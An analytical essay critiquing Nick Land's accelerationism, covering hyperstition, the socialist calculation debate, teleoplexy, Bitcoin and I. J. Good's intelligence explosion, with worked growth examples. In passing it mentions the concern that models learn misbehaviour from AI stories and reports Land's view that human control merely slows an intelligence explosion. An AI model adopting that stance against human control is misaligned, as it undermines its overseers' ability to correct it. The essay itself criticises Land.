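On a third reading, expectations about the future steer money in the present. Land says that prices bring in the future as "an abstract magnitude", and investors routinely calculate it. At an interest rate of 7%, a promise of £1,000 in ten years is worth about £508 now. If investors believe a company will earn that much, they will pay for it today, and the company can spend their money immediately. This is uncontroversial, but the cause is a belief that people hold now, and a false belief has the same effect. British investors in the 1840s put fortunes into railways, and many of the lines that Parliament approved never opened.

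The idea of capital as an intelligence arriving from the future is exciting because it implies backward causation, but nearly all the evidence for it concerns expectations. What investors hope for doesn't establish where the process must end. In the Warwick essays, Land moves from the first to the second without an argument. He attempted one years later, under the name teleoplexy.

### Hyperstition

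Around the end of the 1990s the unit adopted the word "hyperstition" for ideas that become real partly by circulating. Heft (2024), in *Abstract Culture*, reprints a part of the unit's journal titled "digital hyperstition". Land had already written in "CyberGothic" that "Markets, desire and science fiction are all parts of the infrastructure".

Suppose a company's shares trade at £10, and a story spreads that it will build household robots. Buyers push the price up by £2, and talk about the rise attracts more buyers. If every £1 of increase leads to another 50p, the rises add up to £4 and the price settles at £14. If every £1 leads to another £1.20, the price passes £60 after ten rounds. The difference is loop gain, which also determines whether a microphone howls or falls silent. Nobody has built a robot yet, but the company now sells 200,000 new shares at £60 and hires engineers with the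 £12 million. If they succeed, a false story will have come true because people told it. If they fail, the rise was only a bubble. In 2021, amateur investors on the internet drove up the shares of GameStop, a struggling American chain of video-game shops. The company sold new shares for more than $1.6 billion but did not find a business to match the price.

Every step in the example runs forward in time. Economists would recognise a self-fulfilling prophecy, like a run that breaks a sound bank because its customers expect it to fail. The unit extended the idea to acknowledged fictions, which nobody has to believe at the start. Its members attributed some of their theories to an invented Professor Barker. When Reynolds visited, Land told him that they would now be reluctant to call Barker imaginary, since they had learned far more from him than from real teachers. This is partly a joke, but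 an imaginary professor can still change what people write.

Hyperstition is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can change where capital is going. If stories help to make the future, a story about restraint might do so too. Land could answer that markets amplify only the stories that promise a profit, and a company planning to stay small would indeed not have raised the £12 million. But governments subsidised solar panels for years because they believed forecasts about the climate, and solar power is now cheap. Most stories come to nothing and people forget them, which makes hyperstition look more powerful than it is. AI safety researchers have since borrowed the word for the worry that models may learn misbehaviour from stories about misbehaving AI.

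### "Meltdown" thirty years on

Land was right about the kind of artificial intelligence that would matter. In 1994 he dismissed expert systems, which follow rules written by people, as "caged", and backed connectionism, the approach now known as neural networks. He added that such systems would escape theory and prediction, and engineers still struggle to explain or predict what their neural networks will do.

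Land was also right about China. "Neo-China arrives from the future" is the best-known line in the essay. China's economy was then less than a tenth the size of America's at market exchange rates, and it is now well over half. Land expected the boom to set off a "neo-mercantilist" panic in Europe and America, and Washington has been raising tariffs on Chinese goods since 2018. But he thought China was succeeding by giving up control from above. The Communist Party kept control of the big banks, censorship and final decisions, so the most impressive case of acceleration happened under one of the world's strongest security systems.

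The year 2012 passed without the collapse Land had predicted. A defender could point out that a neural network won an important image-recognition contest that autumn and set off the present boom in AI. But the timing is a coincidence, and the contest falls well short of Land's claim that "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future". Molecular machines have not dissolved the difference between nature and culture. Universities, which he expected to collapse into the hands of insurgents, still operate. He set the end of the world in a Los Angeles of private armies and feral youth gangs, but murders in the real city fell from more than a thousand in 1992 to below three hundred a year in the 2010s.

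His predictions were most accurate where he followed something already visible, such as China's special economic zones or the revival of neural networks in the 1980s. The wrong ones came mainly from science fiction and from the curve. Because he had said at the outset that he was telling a story, he could take credit for the correct predictions and excuse the wrong ones as fiction.

According to Mackay and Avanessian, the Warwick writers' deepest failure was their prediction that computer networks would dissolve personal identity and leave something stranger in its place. Instead, people on Myspace and Facebook work without pay to cultivate their personal identities more than ever.

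## The market as an information processor, from Hayek to Land

Decades before Land, the Austrian economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek came much closer than he did to explaining how a market could think. They were arguing with socialists about whether a government could run an economy without markets. Land made his debt to the Austrians clear on his blog, as Lê reminded him in *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*.

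### A railway without prices

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), Mises imagined a state that owned every mine, factory and farm and gave its citizens coupons for food, clothes and tobacco. He granted that consumer goods would still have prices of a kind, because people would trade them. If smokers exchanged one cigar for five cigarettes, the tobacco office would have to respect that rate. But nobody would buy or sell blast furnaces, so they would have no price.

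His example of the trouble this causes was a new railway. Suppose engineers can take the line through a hill or around it. The tunnel needs 1,000 tonnes of steel and two million hours of work, and the longer route needs 5,000 tonnes and one and a half million hours. With wages at £10 an hour and steel at £500 a tonne, the tunnel costs £20.5 million and the detour £17.5 million. If steel costs £2,000 a tonne, the tunnel costs £22 million and the detour £25 million, so the tunnel is the better choice. The right answer depends on how badly other people want steel for things like ships and saucepans, which the engineers can learn only from its price.

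Marxists proposed to value everything in hours of labour instead. Mises replied with two imaginary goods, P and Q, each requiring ten hours in total. P takes eight hours of work and two units of a raw material that cost an hour each to extract, while Q takes nine hours and one unit. Measured in labour, the two are equal, though P uses twice as much of a material that may be running short.

Mises admitted more openly than many later admirers of the market that monetary calculation leaves some values out. Someone calculating whether a waterworks will be profitable cannot include the beauty of the waterfall it will spoil, except as a loss of tourists. Mises thought this did little harm because people can weigh the waterfall against the money themselves, but that is true only if whoever makes the decision cares about the waterfall.

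Mises concluded that socialism was "the abolition of rational economy". The Soviet Union then planned its economy for some sixty years, wastefully and with constant shortages, but it also built railways. Mises had shown that planners without prices would choose badly between railway routes, which is a serious criticism but a weaker claim than his conclusion.

### The price of tin

Hayek, who had attended Mises's seminar in Vienna, moved the argument from ownership to knowledge. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he granted that a ministry might collect the best scientific knowledge by appointing the best experts. He was more interested in everyday facts, such as that a particular machine stands idle or that a cargo ship is about to leave half empty. A shipping agent can make a living from knowing which ships have room. By the time he had reported this to a ministry, the ship would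 have sailed, and the ministry's statisticians would have lumped it together with other ships.

If decisions have to stay with people like the agent, those people need some way to take account of everyone else. Hayek's example is tin, which might become scarcer because a mine has closed or because somebody has found a new use for it. He thought it "very significant" that the users of tin don't need to know which of these happened.

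Suppose the price of tin rises from £20 to £25 a kilo. A cannery that uses 100 kilos a day pays an extra £500 a day, so the owner starts selling some of his soup in glass jars. The glassworks needs more soda ash, the price of soda ash rises, and a detergent maker who also uses it looks for a substitute. The detergent maker has adjusted to a flooded mine on another continent without thinking about tin. Hayek pointed out that tens of thousands of people may economise in this way when only a handful know the cause. He called this a "marvel" and said he chose the word to shock readers who took the price system for granted.

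The price of tin conveys only how much other people would give up for the next kilo. It leaves out why they want it, who will now go without, and how long the shortage will last. Hayek overstated his case when he wrote that the causes of a shortage are of no interest to the user, because a cannery owner considering a new bottling line needs to know whether the mine will reopen next month. The price of tin for delivery next year gives him a hint, but he will probably read the newspaper as well. The price also gives him no reason to agree that somebody else should have the tin, which is the root of Negarestani's later objection that a price is a signal and not a reason.

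### The computer in the planning office

In 1936 the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed a way to have prices without private owners, which Jacek Kochanowicz describes in an introduction to Mises's essay. A planning board sets the price of steel, and factory managers look for the cheapest way to produce at that price. The board raises the price if steel runs short and lowers it if steel piles up. Lange thanked Mises for making socialists face the problem and suggested putting a statue of him in the hall of the Central Planning Board. Hayek asked what would stop the managers from cheating. To check that a manager had chosen the cheapest method, an inspector would have to work out all the methods the manager had turned down.

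In the 1960s, near the end of his life, Lange wrote that his answer had become much simpler, because planners could now put their equations into an electronic computer and have the prices in less than a second. He described the market as a pre-electronic computing device that solved the same equations slowly, by feedback, with booms and slumps along the way. Lange, a socialist, was calling the market a computer a generation before the Warwick theorists did, but he considered it out of date. He conceded that some problems might be too big for any computer, and that planners would then have to fall back on the market.

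The American statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, estimated how long the computer would need. His starting point was *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about the Soviet mathematicians who dreamed of an optimal plan. One of them, Leonid Kantorovich, had invented linear programming, a method of choosing quantities so that a weighted total of the output is as large as possible without using more of anything than there is. With *n* quantities to choose, *m* limits to respect and a tolerated error of ε, the number of steps in the best method Shalizi knew of grows in proportion to

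(*m* + *n*)^1.5 × *n*² × log(1/ε)

If the number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of goods, *n*, the solving time grows roughly as *n* to the power 3.5, so a problem a thousand times bigger takes about 30 billion times as long.

The Soviet Union made about 12 million distinct products in 1983. In 2012 a desktop computer could solve a problem with that many quantities in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so the plan has to count each product separately in each place. With a thousand places there are 12 billion quantities, and because computing time grows much faster than the number of quantities, one plan would take 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years. Accepting a rougher answer saves very little time, because computing time grows only with the logarithm of the precision required.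 Calculating only the prices, as Lange wanted, was just as hard, as far as anyone knew.

Computers and methods have improved since 2012, and Shalizi thought that fifty more years of steady doubling in computer speed would make up the factor of 30 billion. But faster machines would not solve two of his other difficulties. Factory managers lie to planners about what they can produce. Somebody also has to choose the weights in the total, such as how many towels a nappy is worth, for millions of goods, which is too many for a dictator to have opinions about or for voters to debate. The market at least shows producers what sells, and Shalizi knew of no other feedback as rich or as easy to use.

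He was still not persuaded that markets find the best plan. The theorems behind that claim fail when production has fixed costs, as with an aeroplane that costs nearly as much to fly empty as full. He also borrowed a thought experiment from Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who won the Nobel prize in economics. A visitor from Mars approaches the Earth with a telescope that shows organisations in green and market transactions in red. The visitor sees large green areas joined by red lines, because most people work inside firms, where managers tell them what to do. If the economy is an information processor, much of its processing is planning done inside firms.

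### An order with no purpose

Hayek used the market as his main example of a spontaneous order. The economist Steven Horwitz, quoted on a Dartmouth College page titled *Friedrich Hayek*, defines such orders as "the products of human action but not human design". For example, people who each take the shortest way across a field eventually wear a path that nobody planned. Languages grow in a similar way. Hayek said that people had stumbled upon the price system without understanding it.

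*F. A. Hayek and the Rebirth of Classical Liberalism*, a survey of Hayek's thought, reports the complaint that his idea of spontaneous order is unclear. Markets illustrate the problem because they are only partly spontaneous. Traders began using prices without anyone's permission, but legislators wrote the company and patent laws on which a modern market depends, and argued over what those laws were for.

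Hayek distinguished an economy in the strict sense, such as a household or a firm, which has aims that somebody set, from a "catallaxy", the order that arises when many households and firms trade with one another. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, published in the 1970s, he stated that a spontaneous order can have no purpose of its own, though it may be very useful to the people in it. The libertarian blog post *Order Without Orderers* (2023) likewise describes the market as existing for no particular reason while letting any number of people pursue their goals. Hayek concluded that, because nobody decides who gains and who loses in a market, it makes no sense to call the result unjust. In *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023), the political scientist Henry Farrell remarks that Hayek even celebrated the market's inability to care whom it crushes.

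### Where Land leaves Hayek

Land used the word "catallaxy" in his 2014 talk, but his position goes well beyond what Hayek's arguments support.

For Hayek, the market is a tool that serves people with very different purposes. Land adds that this tool is better at its work than the people who use it. Most of the support for that claim comes from Hayek, who told those who wanted "conscious direction" of the economy that the whole problem was how to use resources beyond the control of any one mind. But he was comparing the market with a single mind at a single task, matching scarce things to wants. Being better at that task doesn't make the market intelligent, just as a telephone exchange isn't intelligent because it handles more conversations than any operator could follow.

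Hayek's argument left an opening for Land that Hayek probably didn't notice. He wrote of leaving decisions to the "man on the spot", but in his tin example a program that watches stocks of metal and places orders would do just as well. Such programs already do a large share of the trading on many exchanges, and the market could go on processing information with fewer and fewer people in it.

Land then claims that the market has a direction of its own, but Hayek gives no support for this. In his 1945 essay, all purposes belong to individuals, and the market helps them pursue ends "whose relative importance only these individuals know". He also didn't think that history had to lead to markets. He wrote that if people had never stumbled on prices, they might have developed a quite different civilisation, perhaps one like the state of the termites.

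Land's argument also depends on self-reinforcing feedback, but price changes usually correct themselves. When tin becomes expensive, people use less of it and miners dig more, so the price falls again. Lange likened this to a servo-mechanism, a self-correcting device like a thermostat. The growth Land relies on comes from reinvested profit, which is Marx's subject and hardly appears in Hayek's essay. Prices do sometimes run away in bubbles, but they convey information worst then.

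Land's best case for joining the two is that markets pay for improvements in their own processing. In 2010 an American company, Spread Networks, opened a straighter cable between Chicago and New Jersey, built for about $300 million, so that traders could get prices about three milliseconds sooner. The company wanted a profit, and its cable made the market respond slightly faster to news. Land later built his theory on loops of this sort, in which growth adds to the means of growing. The cable shows that traders will spend a great deal on speed, but not that such spending must come to dominate an economy in which people also buy luxuries.

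Hayek's reason for leaving the market alone also differed from Land's. Hayek valued the freedom it gave people to choose their own work and use their own knowledge. If the market stopped giving them that freedom, his argument would be a reason to change it.

Another limit is that prices reflect people's wants only as far as they can pay. When milk is scarce, a cat owner with £3 outbids a mother with £1, so the price reflects the cat owner's wish. Shalizi argues that weighting wants by spending power is as much a choice of values as a planner's list of weights, and that prices would be a better guide to what people need if everyone had roughly equal amounts to spend.

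### Markets, bureaucracies and language models

Shalizi agrees with Land to a surprising extent, though not entirely. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, Shalizi (2010) claims that the singularity has already happened and that we call it the Industrial Revolution. In his account, it produced the market and the modern bureaucracy, vast, inhuman systems that process information and have "an implacable drive" to expand. He apologises for the word "drive" and adds that "purpose" would make these systems sound too human, since they are always calculating but not intelligent in any way we would recognise.

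In *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, classes all three as artificial intelligences because they reduce the world to narrow inputs, such as prices, forms or bits, and then look for patterns in them. This definition covers a tax office as well as a market, which is awkward for Land, who gives capital alone a destiny. If processing more information than any person can were enough to make something an intelligence with a destiny, the Soviet planning ministry would also have been one.

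Farrell and Shalizi (2023), in *Behold the AI Shoggoth*, extended the comparison to language models. Their title refers to an internet joke that drew such models as shoggoths, shapeless monsters from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction, hidden behind a smiling mask. They accept the likeness but say that markets and bureaucracies are older monsters of the same family. In a 2025 *Science* article, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, they and two co-authors, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans, describe prices, government statistics and language models as "lossy" summaries, meaning that nobody can recover the original from them. Before 2008, for instance, central banks followed the economy through a few key variables and paid little attention to housing, where the crisis was building.

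People can also profit from what a summary leaves out. *AI as Social Technology*, which Farrell and Shalizi published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, borrows an example from the historian William Cronon. In nineteenth-century Chicago, dealers sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers could trade wheat without looking at it. Grain elevator owners bought wheat of different qualities and mixed in just enough good wheat to lift the rest into a higher grade. Farmers felt robbed but had trouble explaining how, because the grading rule looked purely technical.

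In the same essay, Farrell and Shalizi name Land among the people they think 1990s science fiction led astray, and say they are unimpressed by stories of markets that suddenly become self-aware. This criticism slightly misses Land, whose claim doesn't require capital to be aware of anything. Their better argument is that people invent things in a way that summaries don't. The *Science* article lists what humans and other animals can do, such as perceiving a changing world, revising their picture of it and setting new goals, and argues that markets and language models only pass on and rearrange the results.

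That argument has become harder to make about language models, which now carry out long tasks by themselves and have produced new mathematics. A system that starts out as a summary of other people's work can evidently become something more. But engineers turned these models into agents by training them on tasks and rewarding success, so anyone who thinks the market has also become an agent has to explain what trained it. Profit is the obvious candidate, and whether it could have done so is a question about accumulation rather than prices.

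Shalizi's practical advice doesn't depend on the answer. He agrees with Marx that each of us faces the market as an alien force, but he thinks the same of bureaucracies and even of democracies. He proposes using these powers to check one another, relying more on markets in some places and more on public provision or expert judgement in others. Land would call this delay, but regulators and courts also process information that the market leaves out.

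The claim that markets process information no person has is true, then, if "no person" means no single person. Hayek thought it "just conceptually possible" that one mind with all the facts could reach the same result, and Shalizi's figure of a thousand years shows how far away that was in 2012. More data and faster computers would close part of that gap, and the world gains both every year. Evgeny Morozov's *The Calculation Debate in the Age of Big Data* discusses a pro-capitalist book that already predicts data will replace prices as the main way of organising an economy. If that happened, machine intelligence would have made the market unnecessary, and it would be hard to keep claiming that the market and machine intelligence are the same thing.

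## Land's mature argument: a loop that grows in order to grow

Hayek's market has no purpose of its own, so anyone who thinks capitalism has one must find it elsewhere. Land finds it in accumulation. He made his case in "Teleoplexy", which Mackay and Avanessian included in their 2014 anthology, in his 2017 introduction to accelerationism, and in *Crypto-Current*, a book about Bitcoin that he began publishing online in 2018. He never sets the steps out in order, but they come to roughly this:

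1. Commerce and industry excite each other, so each makes the other grow.
2. As this circuit closes, it needs less from outside and runs more automatically.
3. In a closed circuit, means such as tools, money and intelligence become ends.
4. A process that improves its own means of improvement is an intelligence.
5. Capital is such a process, so capital is an intelligence, and its growth leads to an intelligence explosion.

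Land writes "techonomic" for technology and economics together, because he thinks they differ only in form. A mill owner who buys a steam engine is both making an investment and changing how his workers spin. Explaining why capitalism's growth should last is harder. Land admits in "Teleoplexy" that only very unusual explosions keep going for long, so he has to show that capitalism is one of them.

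His reason is that the circuit closes, meaning its own products come to supply its needs. In the 1780s craftsmen filed many of the parts for spinning machines by hand. By the 1850s machine tools cut those parts, as well as the parts for new machine tools. Land writes that such a circuit shows "ever greater autonomy, or automation", as if the two words meant the same thing. But a farming family that saves part of each harvest as seed also has a closed circuit, and it can go on for centuries with people doing all the work. Whether machines replace people depends on what each costs, so high wages give an employer a reason to automate that a closed circuit alone does not.

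### The farmer and the spring

Land's account of how means become ends starts from Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, the Austrian economist whose seminar Mises attended. In 1889 Böhm-Bawerk imagined a farmer whose house is some distance from a spring. The farmer can walk to the spring whenever he is thirsty and drink from his hands. He can hollow out a block of wood and carry home a day's water. Or he can fell a row of trees, hollow out the trunks and lay them end to end to carry the water to his door.

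Böhm-Bawerk called the longer methods roundabout. Suppose fetching water takes the farmer an hour a day and building the wooden pipe takes him 200 hours. The pipe gives no water until he finishes it, but within 200 days it has saved him as many hours as he spent building it, and after that he gains an hour every day. He also needs a store of food to live on while he builds, so saving and toolmaking are parts of one act. Land adopts this idea when he calls them "a single social process".

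So far the farmer still wants water, and the pipe is only a means to it. Competition reverses this, as Lê explains more clearly than Land does. Suppose the farmer and a neighbour both start selling pipes, and each makes £1,000 a year. The farmer spends his profit on a better house. The neighbour buys a boring machine that halves his costs, and the next year he sells at a price the farmer can't match. The farmer must now buy a machine too or give up the trade. If he buys one, the neighbour loses his advantage and needs a better machine. Lê concludes that competition forces producers to put most of their profits back into the means of production, which become an end in themselves. The neighbour now wants to sell more pipes so that he can afford the better machines he needs to sell still more.

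Critics of modern life have long complained that it makes people serve their tools. Land calls this complaint the Perennial Critique and thinks it is accurate. His own description, a "monstrous reign of the tool", is even harsher than theirs, but he doesn't share their wish to put people back in charge. He coined "teleoplexy" for a purpose that nobody had at the start and that arises when means become their own end.

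The mechanism is real and describes firms well, but it describes whole economies less well. The neighbour's machine is profitable only while somebody buys pipes, and people buy pipes for the water. Household spending still makes up more than half of world output, and investment about a quarter. Land says only that the reversal is a tendency, and he could reply that companies will one day sell mostly to other companies' machines. Böhm-Bawerk thought that the purpose of production was consumption, and that each further lengthening of the process usually adds less than the one before. The first pipe saves the farmer an hour a day, while a better pipe might save him a few minutes on repairs.

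Land also applies the reversal to minds. According to Lê's *Spirit in the Crypt* (2019), Land holds that anyone who wants anything must want the intelligence to get it, and so wants intelligence above all. This is a claim about what it means to have a goal, and the pipe-makers' rivalry does not support it.

### Money without a bank

Land's Warwick essays treated the state and its regulators as obstacles, but did not explain how capital would otherwise get the sound money and contract enforcement it needs. Bitcoin seemed to offer both. Its pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, complained in February 2009 of "all the trust that's required" by ordinary money, in a post that Liminal's *Liberty, Equality, Neutrality* quotes. Savers must trust the central bank not to debase the currency and their own bank to look after their deposits.

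A digital coin is only data, and anyone can copy data. Alice could send her one coin to Bob for a bicycle and a copy of it to Carol for a guitar. A bank prevents this by keeping a single set of accounts. Bitcoin replaces the bank with a public ledger, and thousands of computers each keep a full copy. About every ten minutes, one computer adds a page of new payments. Computers called miners compete to add each page by searching for a number that gives a result below a set limit when combined with the page. The search takes a vast number of guesses, though anyone can check the answer instantly. The winner receives new coins. To erase her payment to Bob, Alice would have to redo the guessing for that page and every later one, and overtake all the other miners as they keep adding pages. With that much computing power, she would usually earn more by mining honestly.

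Nobody has to be trustworthy for this to work, because the reward enforces the rules, as the police do elsewhere. In *Crypto-Current, An Introduction to Bitcoin and Philosophy*, Land admires how the people who produce the coins also decide which payments count. The system also reinforces itself, because a higher price attracts more miners, more miners make cheating harder, and safer money attracts more buyers.

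Land also argues that property comes down to holding keys, the secret numbers that let someone spend a coin. A bank asks its customers who they are, but a program can hold a key as well as a person can. A machine could in principle earn coins, keep them and pay for its own electricity, so Land reads Bitcoin as a step toward capital that runs without trusted people. In *Crypto-Current* he declares that "Money thinks" and says we have no grounds for being sure that money and general intelligence are different. This reverses the burden of proof, since he is the one claiming that they are the same.

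Land also says of the ledger, "It is now known what happened, without argument." This is true of Bitcoin payments but of little else. If Alice pays Bob in Bitcoin for a bicycle and he never sends it, the ledger shows a valid payment, and Alice still needs a court.

Bitcoin has needed people too. In August 2010 somebody exploited a programming error to create 184 billion coins. Nakamoto and other developers issued a corrected program within hours, and the miners abandoned the pages that contained the false coins. Between 2015 and 2017 Bitcoin's users fought over how many payments a page should hold, until some left and started a rival currency. Land calls this fight one of the most important conflicts of the age, and he credits Bitcoin with letting the two sides split without agreeing. But people wrote the rules that the program enforces, and they can rewrite them.

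Bitcoin is also a strange example of a runaway process, because it regulates its own pace. About every two weeks the program adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle so that miners keep adding one page every ten minutes. If miners install twice as many machines, the puzzle becomes twice as hard, and the network handles no more payments than before. The number of coins can never exceed 21 million. The extra machines make the ledger harder to attack but don't improve its design. The Lithuanian philosopher Linartas Tuomas (2022) points out in *Akseleracijos ekstazė* ("The Ecstasy of Acceleration") that they also use a great deal of electricity. Mining uses about as much as a medium-sized country, so this most abstract form of capital depends on power stations.

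### Good's machine and Land's market

I. J. Good described a different loop in 1965. His intelligence explosion begins with an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses the cleverest person at all intellectual work, including designing machines. He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

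Land describes a loop in which the economy produces better means of production, much as Good's machine designs machines that are better at designing. He combines the two ideas in "Teleoplexy", where he expects prices to steer money into automation and self-improving machines until an intelligence explosion follows.

Good's loop starts when a machine becomes better than the best human designers, while Land's has been running since the Renaissance, with people as its parts. Good's machine improves its successor deliberately, because it understands the design. In Land's market, rival companies try many designs and those whose designs cost too much go bankrupt, so nobody needs to know why the winning design succeeded. Good also hoped that people would stay in control, while Land thinks human control slows the loop.

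An explosion of Good's kind could therefore happen without a market, for instance in a government laboratory. Land recognizes this, remarking that a route through the National Security Agency, the American electronic spy service, would look very different. He even allows that somebody might abort the explosion for the sake of a "friendly AI". These concessions are hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody can change where capital is going. They also show that one loop can run without the other, so Land is predicting that the two are one process and has not shown it.

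Land also moves quickly from self-improvement to intelligence. He calls teleoplexy "indistinguishable from intelligence" but offers no test. Natural selection has also improved its own means of improvement, for example by producing sexual reproduction, which combines useful mutations from two parents in one child. Yet few biologists call evolution intelligent. A reader commenting on Lê's *Capitalism as Singularity* reasonably asked why anyone should keep the word "intelligence" for something that works by trying things and retaining what succeeds. Land can use the word this broadly, but then it no longer implies planning or understanding, both of which Good's machine has.

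Neither Good nor Land establishes how much each improvement helps the next. Suppose Good's machine designs a successor that is 10% better, that successor designs one that is 5% better, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine improves on the last, but the hundredth is only about 21% better than the first.

### The missing number

A simple equation shows what is at stake:

dx/dt = k·x^φ

Here *x* is the size of whatever is growing, such as a stock of capital or a level of skill at designing machines, and dx/dt is how fast it grows. The constant *k* sets the starting pace. The exponent φ (phi) measures how much the current size helps further growth. When φ is above zero, a larger *x* grows faster, which is positive feedback.

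If *x* starts at 1 and *k* is 0.03, growth begins at 3% a year for every value of φ. After that the paths separate:

| Years | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.35 | 1.43 |
| 30 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 33.3 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 100 | 6.25 | 20.1 | – |

When φ is 1, growth is compound interest and stays at 3% a year. When φ is 0.5, *x* grows by a larger amount each year but a smaller percentage, which has fallen to 2% by the time *x* reaches 2.25. When φ is 2, the first doubling takes 16.7 years and the second 8.3, and because each doubling takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into 33.3 years. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must break down before then. After ten years, though, the three paths are still so close that they would be hard to tell apart with rough data.

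Positive feedback alone therefore does not imply an explosion. Land writes in "Teleoplexy" that feedback produces only "explosions and traps", but a process with φ at 0.5 is neither, since it keeps growing without reaching infinity in finite time. He is right that acceleration is normal in a circuit that feeds on its own output, if acceleration means only that each year adds more than the last, which is true for any φ above zero. His singularity needs φ to stay above 1, and φ must be well above 1 for it to come soon. At 1.1, with the same *k*, the equation takes 333 years to reach infinity.

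Land doesn't give a value for φ. The dates in "Meltdown" follow the curve for φ = 2, but he chose those dates himself. In 2014 he wrote that accelerationism must eventually measure teleoplexy "or disintegrate trying", and he gave good reasons why that is hard. Suppose the shares of a chip company triple in price. The company may have become better at making chips, or investors may only expect it to, or money may have lost value. The high price also allows the company to raise money and build factories, so the price changes what it is supposed to measure. The critique *Nick Land's Teleoplexia and Capital* adds that computers speed up finance while a falling rate of profit slows capital as a whole. If so, a measure that Land took from financial markets could rise while production lagged.

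Philosophers who defend Good's idea face the same problem. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad argues that it rests on growth assumptions that lack enough support. David Chalmers, for instance, pointed out that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an ordinary person, yet Turing could design a computer while the ordinary person could design almost nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this shows large returns to ability at one moment, while an intelligence explosion needs such returns at every stage.

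Land's case is stronger if machines take over the work of improvement. Suppose φ is 0.5 while a fixed number of people do the research. If machines do it, and their number grows in step with *x*, the right-hand side of the equation gains another factor of *x*. The exponent rises to 1.5, and the curve reaches infinity after 67 years. Replacing people would then turn steady growth into an explosion, which would give automation the importance Land claims for it. This works only if machines can do all the research and if energy and materials keep pace, because a single slow stage would hold back the rest. Land does not make this argument, and its numbers would have to come from economists' measurements of growth.

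### What kind of claim it is

Some of Land's readers treat the thesis as a poetic account of capital rather than a measurable claim. The critic Mark Fisher, who had been part of the Warwick group, gave his students a summary that Carrigan (2021) quotes. On Fisher's account, Land sees capital as a planetary artificial intelligence that, seen from the end, has steered everything before it toward producing it. Fisher compared it to Skynet and called Land's work an "intense poeticisation of the power of capital". Read this way, the thesis needs no value for φ, but it also doesn't predict what will happen.

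In his 2017 introduction, Land comes close to making the thesis true by definition. He says that capital is nothing more than whatever makes society accelerate, and that anything able to keep feeding the acceleration must therefore be capital. Soviet industry grew very quickly in the 1930s, after the state had abolished most private ownership, so by this definition the planners were running capital. No socialist alternative could then be evidence against Land, because any that succeeded would count as capital, and the thesis no longer implies anything about markets.

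In *Capitalism Is Artificial Intelligence*, The Dangerous Maybe asks what sort of statement Land is making when he equates the two. The concept of capitalism doesn't contain artificial intelligence as the concept of a bachelor contains "unmarried", and observation has not yet shown that they are identical. The essay's answer is that if the singularity arrives, the statement will turn out to have been true by definition. This is ingenious, but only the singularity's arrival could settle the matter, because if it hasn't happened by 2100, a believer can still expect it later.

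Lê defends the thesis as a truth about all action. He defines capitalism as the reversal of means and ends combined with competition that selects the better means. He thinks every being that pursues goals does some of this, and that modern industry is only its highest development. He also writes in the note to *Capitalism as Singularity* that the technological singularity has already happened. But if every pursuit of a goal is a little capitalist, so is a squirrel burying nuts, and the word no longer identifies what changed in the last few centuries. The Tiv pursued goals for generations under rules that prevented people from turning yams into fortunes.

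Land agreed with much of this when the two men talked, but he objected that politics can contain capitalism. He thinks China was extremely good at preventing it for centuries, and that it broke out in northern Italy because the city-states could not agree on anything. If one city turned an engineer away, he could take his invention to a rival, which would use it to gain an advantage. Land called capitalism "a failure of human society". This is a better historical explanation than an invasion from the future, and it makes the outcome depend on whether people manage to cooperate. Land then drew back from that conclusion and compared the problem to Calvinism, in which God has settled everything and people must still choose. He admitted that Calvinists never resolved it.

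Tuomas asks how Land can know that capital is heading towards machine intelligence if it moves by its own rhythm, beyond human understanding. It might go nowhere, or stop itself by wrecking the climate. Writing in early 2022, Tuomas thought that interest in the singularity had faded. ChatGPT overturned that judgement within the year, but his question doesn't depend on it. Land warns in *Crypto-Current* that "teleological thinking typically goes wrong", because people claim to know an end they cannot see, but in the next paragraph he says that Bitcoin was "a piece of destiny from the beginning".

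## Left accelerationism and rationalist inhumanism

Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek agreed with Land that capitalism had produced the most advanced economy in history, and with Marx that nobody should try to go back to an earlier one, but they didn't want capitalism to determine the future. Their *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics*, published on the website Critical Legal Thinking in May 2013, urged the left to take over what capitalism had built and put it to other uses.

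Williams and Srnicek accused Land of confusing speed with acceleration. A company that used to release a slightly better phone every year and now does so every six months has gained speed, but it still chooses what to make according to profit. They used "acceleration" to mean a process that can also change direction. They also restored the half of Deleuze and Guattari's theory that Land had left out, in which capitalism reimposes constraints even as it removes them. Their example was the 1980s, when Thatcher and Reagan deregulated business while calling for a return to Victorian family values.

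Williams and Srnicek's main charge was that capitalism now holds technology back. Companies fought over patents, and Apple and Samsung were then suing each other around the world. Keynes had predicted in 1930 that people would eventually work three hours a day, but full-time workers in Britain still worked more than seven. Williams and Srnicek complained that nothing was developing except "marginally better consumer gadgetry". That complaint looks weak now, because within three years a private company had landed a reusable rocket, and within ten another had released ChatGPT. They could rightly reply that governments had paid for much of the research behind both, but private firms hardly held the results back.

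### The springboard

Williams and Srnicek called the existing infrastructure "a springboard to launch towards post-capitalism". For instance, a supermarket's warehouses, lorries and stock-control software would keep moving food, but under a plan that served common needs. They wanted the left to learn economic modelling and statistics so that it could plan better than earlier socialists had.

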